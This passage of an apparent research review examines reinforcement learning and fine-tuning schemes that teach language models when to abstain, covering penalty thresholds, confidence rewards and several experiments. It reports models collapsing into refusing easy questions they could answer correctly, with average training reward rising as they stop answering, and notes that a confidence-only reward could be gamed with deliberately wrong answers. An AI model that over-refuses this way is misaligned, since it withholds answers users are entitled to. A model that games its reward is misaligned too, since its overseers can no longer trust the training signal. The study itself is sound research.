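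The critical penalty may explain part of that difference. If the λ = 0 model's accuracy on MATH is a fair guide, the critical penalty there was about 7.7, and only the λ = 10 model was trained above it. The medical models started at about 48% accuracy, which puts their critical penalty just below 1. But those trained at penalties of 2 and 5 still learned to answer a small share of the questions, with accuracy above their thresholds, rather than abstain on all of them. The critical penalty predicts which way training pushes at first, but not whether the model will learn to keep answering the questions it is most likely to get right.

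Better evidence for the race comes from a logic task in which the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unchecked reply or attempt a proof that a program would check. In a control version, attempts earned random rewards with the same average at the start, so getting better at proofs did not increase the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov ran nine matched pairs in which the unchecked reply initially earned more than an attempt. The model kept attempting proofs in five of the nine runs with real checking, but stopped in all nine runs with random rewards.

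This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs that began with a high reward for proofs still attempted them on at least 67% of the relevant problems after the reward fell. In three runs that had the lower reward from the start, that share dropped to between 4% and 15%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this schedule on abstention.

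### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why training may take a very long time to correct a model that has stopped answering easy questions, even though the model could earn points by answering them again.

Let a be the model's probability of answering a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, the quantity that training adjusts. The average push on v is proportional to

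a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Here m is the expected score of answering, p − (1 − p)λ. The term β(v − v₀) comes from a KL penalty, a standard safeguard against the model drifting from its original behaviour. β is the strength of this KL penalty, and v₀ is the original value of v.

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. A model that almost never answers is rarely rewarded for being right, so training does little to make it answer more. The safeguard's effect shrinks by the same factor, so it does little to correct this.

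For a question the model usually gets right, m is positive, so training on that question alone would never drive a to zero. The collapse comes from training on other questions. The model uses largely the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question, so training it to decline hard ones also lowers its probability of answering easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate adjustable v for every question would not collapse in this way.

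They tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard questions, which it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything lost points. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones.

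The problem can be hard to see in the training records because average reward rises as the model stops answering. A model that answers every question starts with a negative average reward, while one that answers none earns zero.

Models that stop answering can start again. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same study almost entirely stopped answering within ten steps, stayed near a 0.0001 probability of answering for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering the easy questions again. The puzzle model trained at λ = 10 in *Honesty over Accuracy* recovered much sooner, declining 97% of the easier puzzles at step 80 but only about 10% by step 300. *Honesty over Accuracy* interprets this as a sign that the model was learning where to abstain, while Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that its answers improved just in time.

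Che and colleagues also found that a common version of the training algorithm can erase the effect of the penalty λ. This version subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain, scoring 0, and one is wrong, scoring −λ. The average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's rescaled score is −√7, or about −2.65, whatever λ is. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets about +2.65. When answers are this rare, the algorithm treats every penalty as if it were 1. It rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer set λ = 9 to require 90% confidence.

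The experiments used one family of models and a mixture of questions designed so that answering all of them would lose points overall. The model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. Che and colleagues did not test refusals that appear in free text or after long reasoning. They point out that published successes with this kind of reward used λ = 1, where the rescaling changes nothing and answering everything is less likely to lose points.

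### One model that reads the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* trained a single adjustable model on MATH, drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 during training and including it in the prompt. The model abstained more at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

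A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly higher than the one whose prompt stated the penalty. This can happen because the reward is linear in the penalty, λ, so a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same average reward as it would under a fixed penalty of 3.6. Training improves on that only if the model learns to make different decisions at different penalties.

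On these problems, a model would have gained very little by learning to use the stated penalty. The model trained at λ = 2 averaged 0.654 points per problem when scored at all five penalties. Switching to the model trained at each penalty would have raised the average to 0.682. As a rough estimate from the published scores, using the stated penalty perfectly would therefore have added about 0.03 points per problem, mostly from λ = 10. The incentive to use the stated penalty should be stronger on harder problems, where the best decision changes more often between penalties.

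Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that wrote *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, got an even flatter result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each one. The prompt gave the threshold, t, and the matching penalty, t/(1 − t), in the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

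In this preliminary experiment, the researchers tested the model at intervals over 60 training steps on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model refused more as training went on, but it refused about equally often at every threshold given in the prompt. It refused often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, so it frequently got fewer problems right than a model trained in the ordinary way.

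The researchers blame a noisy training signal. The same mistake loses 0.11 points when the threshold is 0.1 and 9 points when it is 0.9, which makes it hard for training to produce one consistent strategy. The choice of thresholds may have made the over-refusal worse. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows so fast as t approaches 1 that its average over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite, so a model that ignores the threshold would do best by refusing anything it is not certain of. This effect would have been weaker if the algorithm rescaled the rewards within each group, as the usual version does.

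### Showing the model which questions to decline

Moon tried teaching the threshold rule through supervised fine-tuning on example decisions, whereas reinforcement learning leaves a model to discover the rule by trial and error. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B and 2,276 questions from TriviaQA. For each question, Moon estimated the model's chance of being right from the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The example reply was the answer if this estimate was above the stated threshold and an abstention otherwise. The training prompts stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Other examples taught the model to answer whenever the prompt gave no rule or forbade abstaining.

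Moon later trained another version at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The table shows how many questions each version answered.

| Threshold in the prompt | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is the more lenient rule. It was not trained at 0.3. At 0.9, only 3.3% of its training examples contained an answer, so it had in effect learned to answer sometimes at one threshold and almost never at the other. That gave it little basis for generalizing to other thresholds.

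After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. Only 0.1% of questions showed a reversal, compared with 14.6% for the version trained at two thresholds. On the penalty scale, the model also gained about 8 points per hundred questions at an unseen threshold of 0.4 and about 5 at 0.6. At 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining.

Moon had also set a stricter test in advance. At each unseen threshold, the model's decisions had to be closer to those of a program using that threshold than to those of a program using a neighbouring threshold from training. The model failed this test at every unseen threshold. The test checks whether the model learned the rule behind its examples, so a model could fail it and still respond sensibly to the threshold. The improvement is also uncertain, because Moon trained this version only once and used 50% more examples.

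Changing the prompt's wording could still undo the effect of the training. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions the two-threshold model answered rose from 1% to at least 93%. The four-threshold model also answered 93%. When the prompt gave a penalty instead of a threshold, the two-threshold model answered between 32% and 42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty rose. Both models seem to have learned to abstain partly in response to the form of the training prompt, and neither could be relied on to abstain appropriately if users described the stakes in their own words.

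The same two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, the trained model scored about 9 points per hundred questions, while the released version scored −5. Its training data included many more answers at the strict threshold of 0.9, where 29% of examples contained one. The model also chose better which questions to answer when it was trained on estimates of its own chances of being right than on another model's, which suggests that it learned something about its own knowledge. OLMo 3 showed no such difference. The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, and a good score at 0.75 does not establish that the model answers steadily fewer questions as the threshold rises.

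### Training confidence and applying the threshold outside the model

After the prompted threshold failed, Wu and colleagues trained the model to always give an answer and state its confidence c. A program, rather than the model, then withheld the answer if c was below the threshold.

They derived the reward from the original scoring rule. At each threshold t, they scored a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which again makes t the break-even point. They then averaged the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with the program answering whenever t was at or below the model's stated probability, c. This gives a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c = p. Every reply therefore trains the model for all thresholds at once, and the best strategy is to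 state an accurate probability.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model's confidence scored 0.90 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The same model given ordinary reinforcement learning instead scored 0.79, and GPT-5 scored 0.71. The training did not lower accuracy, which was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

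Some of this improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the training had used only mathematics. The separation score rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects, and the better separation supports them. But the model knew only about 6% of the answers and still overstated its chance of being right by 46 percentage points, so it would give many wrong answers at moderate thresholds.

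Che and colleagues recommend the same approach as a remedy for collapse. A model that always answers keeps getting feedback on whether it was right, so its training signal does not vanish. They say training must also reward correct answers. If it rewarded only accurate confidence, a model with a 40% chance of answering a hard question correctly could get a higher reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero. By the end of their 7-billion-parameter run with this method, the model answered 98% of a set of easy questions at 94% accuracy. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

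Applying an external threshold to a fixed confidence ensures that coverage never rises with the penalty, but it does not ensure the best decisions. *Honesty over Accuracy* compared its separate MATH models with one model trained to state its confidence under a similar reward. They did about equally well at λ = 0. At λ = 10, the model trained for that penalty got 63% right and 2.8% wrong, while the thresholded model got 43% right and 2.6% wrong. Many of the thresholded model's right answers were withheld because their stated confidence was below the required 0.91.

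Even when a program applies the threshold perfectly, the abstention rate can barely change as the penalty rises. That model's rate was 13.2% at λ = 2 and 13.3% at λ = 5 because its stated confidence was almost never between 0.67 and 0.83, the thresholds for those two penalties.

Moon's attempts to train confidence had mixed results. Two of three training runs on OLMo 3 produced a model that stated 29% confidence for nearly every answer, so a threshold could not separate the answers to give from those to withhold. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 7 points per hundred questions at t = 0.75 when a threshold on its trained confidence determined whether it answered, close to the 9 points it scored when trained directly on whether to answer or abstain.

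How well an external threshold works also depends on the questions used to calibrate it. Moon used TriviaQA to convert the models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to the more obscure questions in PopQA. The program let through 29% of the answers, but so many of them were wrong that it scored no better than always abstaining.
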